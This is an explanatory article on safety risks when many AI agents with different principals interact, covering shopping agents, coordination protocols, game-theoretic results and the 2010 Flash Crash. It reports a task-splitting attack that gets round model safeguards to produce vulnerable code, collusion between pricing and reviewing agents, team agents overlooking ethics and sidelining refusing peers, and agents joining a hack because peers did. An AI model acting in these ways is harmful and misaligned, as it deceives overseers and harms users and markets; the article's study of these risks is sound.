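# Safety Risks of Large Populations of AI Agents with Different Owners

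## AI agents, their principals and the systems they share

Multi-agent safety is the part of AI safety that deals with harm arising from the way AI systems affect one another. Most safety work examines one system at a time. Researchers test whether a model, or a product that uses it, does what its users want and refuses what it should refuse. Systems that have all passed such tests may still cause harm once many of them, belonging to different people and companies, trade with each other, edit the same files and read each other's messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers still build and test their systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact. More than forty researchers wrote the survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems.

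### Agents and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the country's government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. In the agents that businesses now use, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does the planning. Ordinary software turns the model's output into clicks, file edits or messages and feeds the results back in.

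Under this definition, a model becomes an agent when somebody gives it a browser, runs it in a loop and asks it to continue until it has found a train and booked a seat. The same model is not an agent if it answers one question and stops. Self-driving cars and chess engines also run in such loops, but each does only one kind of job.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which may not be the company that trained the model or the one that runs the servers. Everyday use of the word "owner" doesn't distinguish between these parties. If a shopper uses an assistant to bid in an auction, she is its principal, and a rival bidder's assistant may run on the same model. The principal matters most here because two principals can want different things even when their agents are identical copies.

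### One principal or several

Several agents can work together for a single principal. Reid and colleagues note that some coding tools start worker agents that handle parts of a programming job in parallel while a lead agent assigns the tasks. The programmer who launched them, or her employer, can in principle read every log, rewrite every instruction and switch off the whole team.

*MPAC* (2026), which proposes a coordination protocol for agents, describes a case in which nobody has that authority. Alice runs a coding agent that looks after security, and Bob runs one that looks after code quality. Both agents can edit everything in the shared repository that holds the project's code. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither Alice nor Bob has authority over the other's agent. If Alice's agent adds a safety check and Bob's deletes it as clutter, no rule determines which edit stands,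 so Alice and Bob have to notice the problem and talk. The paper describes the same pattern among relatives' agents planning a holiday together and different legal teams' agents drafting a joint contract.

Alice's and Bob's agents form an agent population, which is a set of agents that affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to. Reid and colleagues count any channel as a link between agents, including a file system that both read and write, so Alice's agent can change what Bob's agent does by changing a shared file, even if the two never exchange messages. A population is multi-principal when its agents act for different principals and no one is in charge of all the agents.

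Control over a system of agents can be partial. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. These range from a single organisation governing every agent to agents meeting on the open internet with no common rules. A marketplace falls in between because its operator can write rules and expel agents that break them, but does not control the agents that other companies bring.

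### Four agents in one purchase

An ordinary purchase could involve four AI agents, each acting for a different party. A woman asks her assistant to buy walking boots in her size for under £120. The assistant searches, picks a shop and asks the shop's sales agent about the boots. The sales agent reports what is in stock and offers a discount. A payment company's agent checks that the charge is within what she authorised, and the marketplace that hosts the shop uses its own agent to screen orders for fraud.

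| Agent | Principal | What it has access to | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | The shopper | Her budget and instructions, public shop pages, the checkout | The shopper, the supplier of the assistant, or a site that blocks it |
| Seller's agent | The shop | Stock, the lowest price the shop will take, its own conversation with the buyer's agent | The shop or its software supplier |
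| Payment agent | The payment company | The amount, the payee, the shopper's spending limit | The payment company |
| Platform's agent | The marketplace | Orders and traffic across the whole marketplace | The marketplace |

None of the four agents has the full record. The payment agent receives an amount and a payee but not the conversation that produced them, so it cannot tell a fair price from one that the sales agent talked the buyer's agent into. The marketplace's agent can compare thousands of orders but does not have the instructions behind them.

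Breaking off the sale is easier, since any of the four principals can withdraw. However, they cannot correct somebody else's agent. If the shop's staff notice that the assistant has misread the size chart, they can cancel the order, but the assistant will make the same mistake at the next shop.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. In September 2026 Shopify, whose software runs online shops, opened the checkouts of all its eligible merchants to agents working in a shopper's browser, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026). These agents can read the checkout page, enter discount codes and edit the delivery details, but they need the shopper's agreement before they buy anything. Access was on by default, and McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, found no opt-out in the documentation. Amazon blocks outside agents,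 and other retailers have set their own limits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A shop's ability to block outside agents therefore depends a good deal on the platform it uses.

Retailers that admit AI shopping agents can see them arrive but cannot connect their visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). If an agent compares prices and leaves the buying to its user, the retailer may not be able to tell that visit from one where the user lost interest.

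### The infrastructure they share

The marketplace in the example is one kind of shared digital infrastructure, meaning the systems that agents of different principals use together. The main kinds are:

- markets, from online shops to stock exchanges, where agents buy, sell and set prices
- code repositories, where one agent's edit becomes another's starting point
- forums and other public sites, where agents post text that other agents read
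- computers, when several users' agents run on the same machines and draw on the same memory and processing time
- networks, and the protocols that fix how messages travel over them

On top of these, developers can add services meant specifically for agents, such as identity registries, reputation systems and shared logs.

Two protocols come up often, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP is a standard way for an agent to find and use outside tools and data sources. A2A lets agents from different makers find one another, exchange messages and coordinate tasks, and it has features for checking which agents may take part. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. In the boots example, the assistant might look up the woman's past orders through MCP and question the shop's sales agent through A2A.

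*MPAC* argues that MCP and A2A together still leave a gap. MCP covers an agent's use of its tools. A2A, on the paper's reading, covers delegating work, which presupposes someone with the authority to delegate it. Alice's agent could send Bob's a well-formed request to restore the deleted check, and Bob's agent would not have to comply. The paper's own protocol is meant to fill this gap, so its authors have some reason to exaggerate it, but no message format can by itself give Alice authority over Bob's agent.

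### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. For one report, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either convention works if everybody follows it. Both copies aimed to let the vehicle through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and one team controlled both of them, so the result illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen on real roads.

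Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and cooperation would have been better. Hammond and colleagues apply the term to any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In one of their everyday examples, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. If every diner's assistant did the same, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

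Collusion is cooperation between agents that were supposed to compete or to check each other. Two shops' pricing agents are colluding in this sense if they both keep prices higher than competition would, even if neither shop asked them to. An agent assigned to review another agent's work is also colluding if it lets the other's errors through.

The authors expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

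The scheme works less well for populations that nobody designed, because it relies on an intended behaviour for the system as a whole, and a multi-principal population may not have one. The two shops might be pleased with their pricing agents. Calling the result collusion takes the side of the customers, or of competition law, which is usually reasonable but is a judgement about whose interests count.

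Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, conditions that make these failures more likely. In plain words:

- Information asymmetries: one agent has information that another lacks, which leaves room for misunderstanding and deceit.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in which agents connect to which, can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition spread whichever behaviour pays, safe or not.
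- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to each other's adaptations, and the loop can run out of control.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, so deals that would have helped both sides fall through.
- Emergent agency: the group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: a crowd of connected agents gives attackers new weapons and new targets.

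The factors overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete. They are also not unique to AI, since a stock exchange full of human traders has most of them.

### How common such populations are in late 2026

Populations of agents with different principals still seem to be uncommon, though nobody has a proper count. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals, says that most cases today involve teams of agents under a single principal, while ecosystems of agents from different principals are beginning to emerge. The funders want to encourage research on these ecosystems, which makes their statement that they are rarer somewhat more credible.

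A survey of more than 500 technical leaders by the AI company Anthropic, *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), reported that 57% of organisations used agents for work with several stages. Only 16% had agents running processes across multiple teams, which is still far from having agents deal with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of industry representatives, found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The agents that faced customers mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. But some unplanned interactions had begun, as consumers' own assistants started to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

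More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Stripe's total payments over the same period in 2025 were $40 billion, which would make the agents' share roughly one dollar in 2,000. Distrust is one likely reason. While 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

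Order counts are a rough measure of how often agents interact. An agent's order may go through an ordinary checkout page with no second agent behind it, so purchases between agents are probably rarer than these figures suggest. But the count omits agents that visit forty shops and leave payment to their users, as well as agents that edit a shared repository or post on a forum. The figures also come from very early in the development of agent shopping, which Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called "a three-month-old technology".

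## Why safe individual agents can make an unsafe population

Populations of agents with different principals are still uncommon, so the case for worrying about them rests more on argument than on a record of accidents. The weak claim is that testing agents in isolation does not show that a population of them is safe. The strong claim is that no set of properties of the individual agents would make the population safe. If only the weak claim is true, better training and testing of the agents might be enough. If the strong claim is true, safety also requires something outside the agents, such as rules, institutions or shared infrastructure.

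The strong claim is false if taken literally, because a population of agents that refuse every request is harmless. *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) mentions a less drastic case, in which no agent's actions can affect how well any other agent does. Improving one agent then cannot make the whole worse, but the agents also lose every benefit of interacting. The claim is therefore interesting only for agents that do useful work and affect one another while doing it.

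Writers on the subject often slide between the two claims. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, warn in their abstract that "individually aligned agents" can drift into collusion. Later they write of agents that "appear aligned in isolation", which is a good deal weaker. (Alignment, in this literature, usually means that an AI system acts on its principal's values and preferences.)

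### An idea older than language models

Bernardo Huberman's 1988 collection *The Ecology of Computation* compared networks of programs to ecologies and markets. Such networks can violate what Jensen and Lesser later named the local improvement assumption, which is roughly that when one agent gets better at its own job, the whole system gets better too.

In the simplest counterexample, ten agents share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 for useful work, or 8 each. An eleventh agent then joins because it gains by doing so. Switching now uses 22 units, so useful work falls to 78 and each agent gets about 7, even though none of them has malfunctioned.

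The idea reached AI safety around 2019. That year, David Manheim catalogued ways in which several AI systems can fail together when each optimises too hard for an imperfect measure of success. The same year, Eric Drexler described a future of many specialised AI services, which some people hoped would be safer than a single general agent.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, observed that most safety research dealt with one person delegating to one system. They expected this to change, because once someone can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders have reasons to seek some control over it and competitors have reasons to copy it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguished "vertical" coordination, between a machine and its principal, from "horizontal" coordination among several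 principals whose preferences all count. Alignment research mostly concerns the vertical kind, and it could succeed completely while the principals' goals still conflicted.

### Loyal agents with diverging interests

Suppose two companies each send an agent to collect records from the same public database. Each agent can hold back, sending requests at a moderate pace, or flood the database with them. If both flood it, the database becomes very slow. The numbers below represent the benefit to each company.

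| | B's agent holds back | B's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A's agent floods** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B's agent holds back, A's agent gets 5 by flooding and 3 by holding back. If B's agent floods, A's agent gets 1 by flooding and 0 by holding back. Flooding is better for company A either way, so an agent loyal to A floods. The same reasoning applies to B's agent, so the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each ends up with 1 but would have had 3 if both agents had held back.

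An inspector who examined only A's agent would find nothing to correct. The agent understood its instructions and made the choice that was best for Company A, whatever the other agent did. Company A would have no grounds for complaint either, because it would have been left with 0 if its agent had held back.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove a general version in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They score each agent on how closely its preferences match its principal's and how well it responds to the other agents' actions. Even when every agent has perfect scores, a game with two players and two actions can have a single equilibrium (an outcome that neither agent can improve on by changing only its own choice) in which the principals lose almost everything they could have had. They measure the loss as the gap between the best achievable average payoff and the actual one,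 divided by the full range of payoffs. For the database it is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 40%. If the payoffs were instead 99 each for mutual restraint, 100 and 0 when only one agent floods, and 1 each for mutual flooding, the agents would reason the same way and the loss would be 98%.

Giving the agents similar interests does not remove the problem either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. The two payoffs never differ by more than 4, so the players want nearly the same thing. But each gains by going one below the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the players' interests are arbitrarily close to identical.

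These results support the strong claim, provided that "individual properties" means loyalty and competence. The paper also shows that if the agents are loyal and competent and can work together to reach the best total available to them, then no principal can do better without another doing worse. This last ability, called collective capability, belongs to the group and might come from communication, binding promises or institutions. It can take any value while all the other scores stay fixed, which is roughly the weak claim in mathematical form. Watching agents act alone therefore does not reveal how well they will act together.

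Language models fail in situations of this kind, at least in simulation. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark in which 15 models managed a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. The models are now old, and a single team ran all of them.

### Small errors that compound

A population can also fail when its principals all want the same thing. Suppose 20 agents, each with a different principal, handle an order in sequence, from the supplier's quote to the delivery, and each does its step correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one order in five goes wrong, although every principal can truthfully report a success rate of 99%. For the chain to reach 99%, each agent would have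 to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

A single agent doing 20 steps in a row would have the same 82% chance of success, so the problem isn't specific to populations. Separate ownership matters because each principal measures only its own step, and it may be nobody's job to measure the whole chain. A reviewer that catches nine in ten errors after each step raises the chain's success rate to about 98%, but only if it doesn't tend to miss the same errors the agents make. That is a worry when the reviewer and the agents all run on the same model.

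Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any shortfall from perfect play, however small, there is a game in which perfect play gives everyone the best possible result but play within that shortfall can leave everyone close to the worst. A very long chain of agents behaves similarly. If every order depends on 500 agents, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, fewer than one order in a hundred would succeed. Sourbut and colleagues add that in many games, small shortfalls do far less harm.

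Compounding errors support only the weak claim. Making each agent reliable enough would fix any given chain, but the reliability required depends on the chain's length and structure, which tests of a single agent do not measure.

### Selection for whatever pays

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour. A radio message reports whales and tells the boats to abort. Ninety turn back with empty holds, while the other ten carry on and return with a catch. Bariach and Law then ask how many boats will turn back next time.

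The answer depends on how strongly captains respond to each other's profits. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the captains who still heeded warnings stopped after each trip, the number ignoring them would rise from 10 to 54 after three trips.

The behavior of a population of AI agents can change without any agent deciding to change. A shop can replace a candid sales agent with one that sells more, and a developer can retrain a model on whatever its customers reward. Both are selection pressures in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

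Selection does not always reduce cooperation, though. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Populations of OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and populations of Google's Gemini often fell below 60%. The models all played the same game, so the difference presumably came from their dispositions.

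That result weakens the argument from selection to the strong claim, since the argument requires that no good disposition could survive the selection pressure. Selection better supports the weak claim, because a test covers only the agents that exist at the time, and a year later the population may consist of different ones.

### Newcomers that nobody tested

Vallinder and Hughes chose which agents took part in their experiment, but nobody controls which agents join an open market or a public forum. Bariach and Law expect any digital environment to contain some agents with different values, some that have gone rogue and some that people have deliberately left unaligned. Even if every agent now in an environment behaves safely, an unsafe one can join later.

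A newcomer can also misuse a safe agent's work. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker splits a forbidden job between two models. A capable model with strict safeguards does the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker model with its safeguards bypassed does the parts the first would refuse. The pair succeeded in producing vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for individual models. A single attacker directed both models in this experiment, but the method would work just as well on a model that belonged to someone else and took requests from strangers.

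This argument supports the strong claim if the claim is only about the agents that one developer or one marketplace controls, because no improvement to those agents determines what the others will do. If the claim is about every agent in the population, the argument shows only that nobody is in a position to give all of them the right properties.

### Do safer agents make safer populations?

Safe individual agents usually do make a safe population. Bariach and Law acknowledge that the safer the agents in an ecosystem, the more likely the ecosystem is to be safe. Sourbut and colleagues found the same tendency in randomly generated games, where the principals' average payoff rose with both the agents' loyalty and their competence. The four arguments above don't justify neglecting the safety of individual agents.

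Instructing more agents to behave safely does not always make a population safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports simulations in 16 languages that varied the proportion of agents instructed to behave safely. A higher proportion reduced what the study calls "collective pathology" in eight languages and increased it in the other eight. Because these instructions were in the prompt, the result may not apply to models trained to be safe.

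Groups can also do better than their members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable people through separation of duties, review and audits, and reports that teams of AI agents can do the same. But somebody has to impose that structure, and one company can impose it on its own agents far more easily than many principals can agree on it.

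### Dispositions that would solve the dilemma

A more ambitious reply is that loyalty is not enough and agents should also be disposed to cooperate. If both agents in the database example held back, both companies would get 3. Willingness to hold back is a property of an individual agent, and a developer can train and test for it. The strong claim fails in a closed population where every agent has this property.

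In an open population, an agent that always holds back may meet agents that flood. It gets 0 each time, so its principal has a good reason to replace it. A more careful agent would hold back only with others that do the same, but it needs a way to identify them. Past behaviour helps if the two agents meet repeatedly. If they run on the same model, each might reason that the other will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning, but it doesn't help when the other agent runs on an unfamiliar model.

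Agents that have no other way to rely on each other to cooperate need reputations or enforceable contracts, which change the game they are playing. Sourbut and colleagues remark that the only option in a true prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and that agents with better means of cooperating would not face one. A disposition to cooperate can be part of an agent, but most of what lets other agents rely on that disposition has to exist outside it.

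Perhaps existing institutions will supply those means. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which people who have safe individual systems can coordinate their use without new technical work. They cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned the production of ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A 14-year delay would be very slow given the pace of AI development. This view may be right, but it still relies on coordination as well as the safety of individual systems.

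### Whether anyone has tested fully aligned agents

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts do not add up to an aligned whole. The paper cites several experiments in support but concedes that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments also use different definitions of alignment; in one, an agent counts as aligned if it sticks to its own default opinion. The concession is important for anyone who suspects that every group failure comes from hidden faults in the members, especially since it weakens the paper's own argument.

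*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents in different roles, using the same model and the same jobs. Ten of the twelve jobs asked for business proposals and drew on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of wrongdoing. The other two asked for software, including a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

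With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, teams did better on average than lone agents at the business goals but worse on ethics. The researchers scored the ethics of the proposals against the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Lone agents refused more often, but about 78% of the gap in ethics scores remained after the researchers removed the refusals. They attribute much of the gap to the division of labour, because agents working on a narrow part of the problem overlooked the ethical limits that applied to the whole. Some agents in the teams refused to take part, but the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

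The lone agents also had faults. Excluding refusals, their proposals to raise painkiller sales averaged 5.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.42 for the teams' proposals. One can therefore read the experiment as showing that teamwork worsened faults the model already had. On that reading, it does not support the strong claim. The weak claim still holds, because anyone who had tested the model only on its own would have been too optimistic about the team.

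Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, not that every model must show the gap. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which builds on their work, says only that individual alignment "may not always transfer". Each team also had one operator and one goal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when principals' interests diverge.

### Evidence from deployed systems

There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assessed the risks of general-purpose AI with guidance from more than 100 experts. It describes errors that spread from agent to agent, and failures that several agents share because they run on the same model or use the same tools. The report found that evidence for such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", though the risks may grow as multi-agent systems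 become more common. Its list of documented reliability problems has only one multi-agent example, in which agents failed to manage shared resources. According to the report, it is also unclear how far older research on software agents applies to agents that run on language models.

That judgment dates from February 2026. Few failures have been recorded, but this is weak evidence that such populations are safe, because few of these populations exist and their operators may not be looking for failures that can't be seen in any single log. It is an equally weak basis for estimating how often they will fail.

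Großmann mentions a more recent incident, a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and took part anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The other agents' conduct clearly mattered, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and classed it as misalignment, so it is not an example of well-aligned agents behaving unsafely as a group.

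## The 2010 Flash Crash: trading programs with separate owners

Financial markets provide much more experience than AI development with programs that act for different owners and affect one another. On 6 May 2010, trading programs took part in a crash that no news explained. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was already down more than 300 points at 2:42 pm. It lost about 600 more in five minutes and regained most of that loss in the next twenty minutes.

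Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs' joint findings, dated 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), are still the usual starting point for studying the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined the futures trading in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using records that identified the account behind every trade.

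### From one sell order to a market-wide crash

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), an electronic exchange. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

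Buyers were already scarce. Standing orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, an October 2010 speech by Gregg Berman, who worked on the investigation at the SEC.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, were among the first to buy what the fund was selling. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. These accounts had handled about a third of the volume over the previous three days, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. They soon needed to sell what they had bought, and because there were few other buyers, they sold largely to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added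 only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares or funds. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts. The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

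Many individual shares kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. Trading firms told the SEC that they had cut back or stopped trading because prices moved so fast that they suspected faulty data, or because they had hit their own risk limits. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman remarked that buyers across the whole market had not put up $25 million for the shares at the 23% discount.

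Some shares had almost no genuine buyers left. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Such prices came from stub quotes, which are offers so far from the market price that the firms posting them don't expect anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

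### How the programs fed one another

Each program followed a rule that its owner had reason to want, and each responded to something that other programs were changing.

| Program | Its rule | What it responded to | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's sell program | Sell 9% of the last minute's volume | Volume | Price and volume |
| High-frequency traders | Trade constantly, hold little | Prices, own holdings | Price and volume |
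| Arbitrageurs | Buy where cheap, sell where dear | The gap between futures and shares | Share prices |
| Stop-loss orders | Sell once the price falls to a set level | Price | Price |
| Firms' own risk controls | Stop when prices move too fast | Speed of price changes, losses | The number of buyers |

The program was supposed to limit its effect on the market by keeping its sales to a small share of total volume, but that volume included resales of its own contracts. If other trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute, and every contract the fund sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale, total volume *V* settles where *V* = 20,000 + 0.09*mV*. The program then sells about 2,000 contracts a minute if each changes hands once, 3,300 if each changes hands five times, and 18,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above about eleven times, there is no stable level, and volume grows every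 minute.

The real program did not keep speeding up like that. It sold an average of roughly 2,700 contracts a minute before the halt and about 7,000 a minute afterwards, when trading was heavier. Still, more volume did make the program sell faster, even when the volume came from traders who did not want to keep what they bought.

In a second feedback loop, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders and made firms withdraw, which left fewer buyers and made the next fall larger. One common warning sign failed because the shortage was in orders further from the current price. Berman reported that the number of orders close to the current price had looked stable for most of the afternoon, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even during the plunge.

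Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change their pattern of buying and selling as prices fell. This is good evidence for the weak claim about testing agents in isolation, because an inspector who had watched one of these programs on 3, 4 and 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour as on the 6th.

The Flash Crash is weaker evidence for the strong claim, because the fund's program ignored price, which was an obvious flaw. With a price limit, the program might have stopped selling at 2:42, and the crash might not have happened. But the flaw only mattered in a thin market full of other programs, and a fund selling in an ordinary week would probably never notice it.

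### The sell order and the manipulator

CME Group, the exchange's owner, objected to the regulators' emphasis on the fund. In a statement that the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduced, the company said that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and that the order was legitimate and in line with market practice. Both points may be true, but a day's volume counts the same contract every time it changes hands. Buyers were offering to take fewer than 50,000 contracts that afternoon, far fewer than the fund was selling.

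A better objection is that the fund sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell and the other 40,000 while it recovered, between 2:45 and 2:51, so the order can't have been enough to cause the crash by itself. Berman answered that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes.

Later research mostly still treats the fund's sell order as part of the explanation, and adds to it. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared the price falls in five crashes with those a model predicts from the amount sold. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted, which suggests that the speed of the selling made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving the fund to rely on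 the buyers in one market.

In April 2015 police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. US authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would misjudge supply or demand. The CFTC alleged in its complaint that he had "directly contributed" to the crash (Nautilus, *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*). He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016). A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his help in identifying other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

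Sarao's guilty plea establishes what he did, but it is little evidence of what the market would have done without him. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the full list of orders, millisecond by millisecond. Sell orders piled up in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with spoofing, but only at prices far from the current one. Such imbalances had little or no relation to later price movements. They concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the fund's order and the state of the market were enough to explain it.

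I would put it more cautiously, but the evidence does lean that way.

Nobody outside the trading firms has their programs' specifications. If some programs reacted to orders far from the current price, Sarao's orders could have driven buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now rule this out.

### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when it passes a set limit. The one that stopped the E-mini triggers when a chain of stop-loss orders is about to push the price out of a permitted range, which was six index points in either direction. The exchange then stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds, though traders can still place, change or cancel orders. After the pause, an auction sets a new starting price.

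Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and the pause let buy orders accumulate. The pause may not have caused the recovery, though the timing suggests it did. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund became increasingly delayed during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and prices began to recover at about the same time. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were out of date. However, most of the firms that Berman's colleagues interviewed used direct feeds from the exchanges and did not consider the delays much of a problem.

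The stock market had no common rule for pausing trading in individual stocks. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks while other exchanges carried on, and each firm had its own rule for when to stop. Berman compared the result to a stadium where everyone can see if all the spectators sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand.

Regulators then introduced common rules:

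- Within months, exchanges began to pause any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more in five minutes. They soon extended the rule to the thousand or so largest companies and some funds.
- From 6 December 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Bans Stub Quotes*. Firms now had to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best available price.
- On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a trial of "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a moving price band and so lets a price recover without a full halt. Thirteen exchanges and the brokers' own regulator were party to the plan.

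These rules did not end disorderly trading. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the gap between buying and selling prices for exchange-traded funds was seven times its average over the next five trading days, according to an analysis on the SEC's website. Trading in many securities paused that morning, and a fund is hard to price when some of the shares it holds aren't trading.

A circuit breaker needs a quantity that someone can measure quickly, a limit fixed in advance, and an operator whom every participant has to obey. The CME had all of these for the E-mini because every trade passed through its computers. The stock market was spread over many exchanges, so it needed a regulator to make them act together. This difference also showed in the investigation, where the CFTC assembled its E-mini data in a few weeks and the SEC took about three months to do the same for shares.

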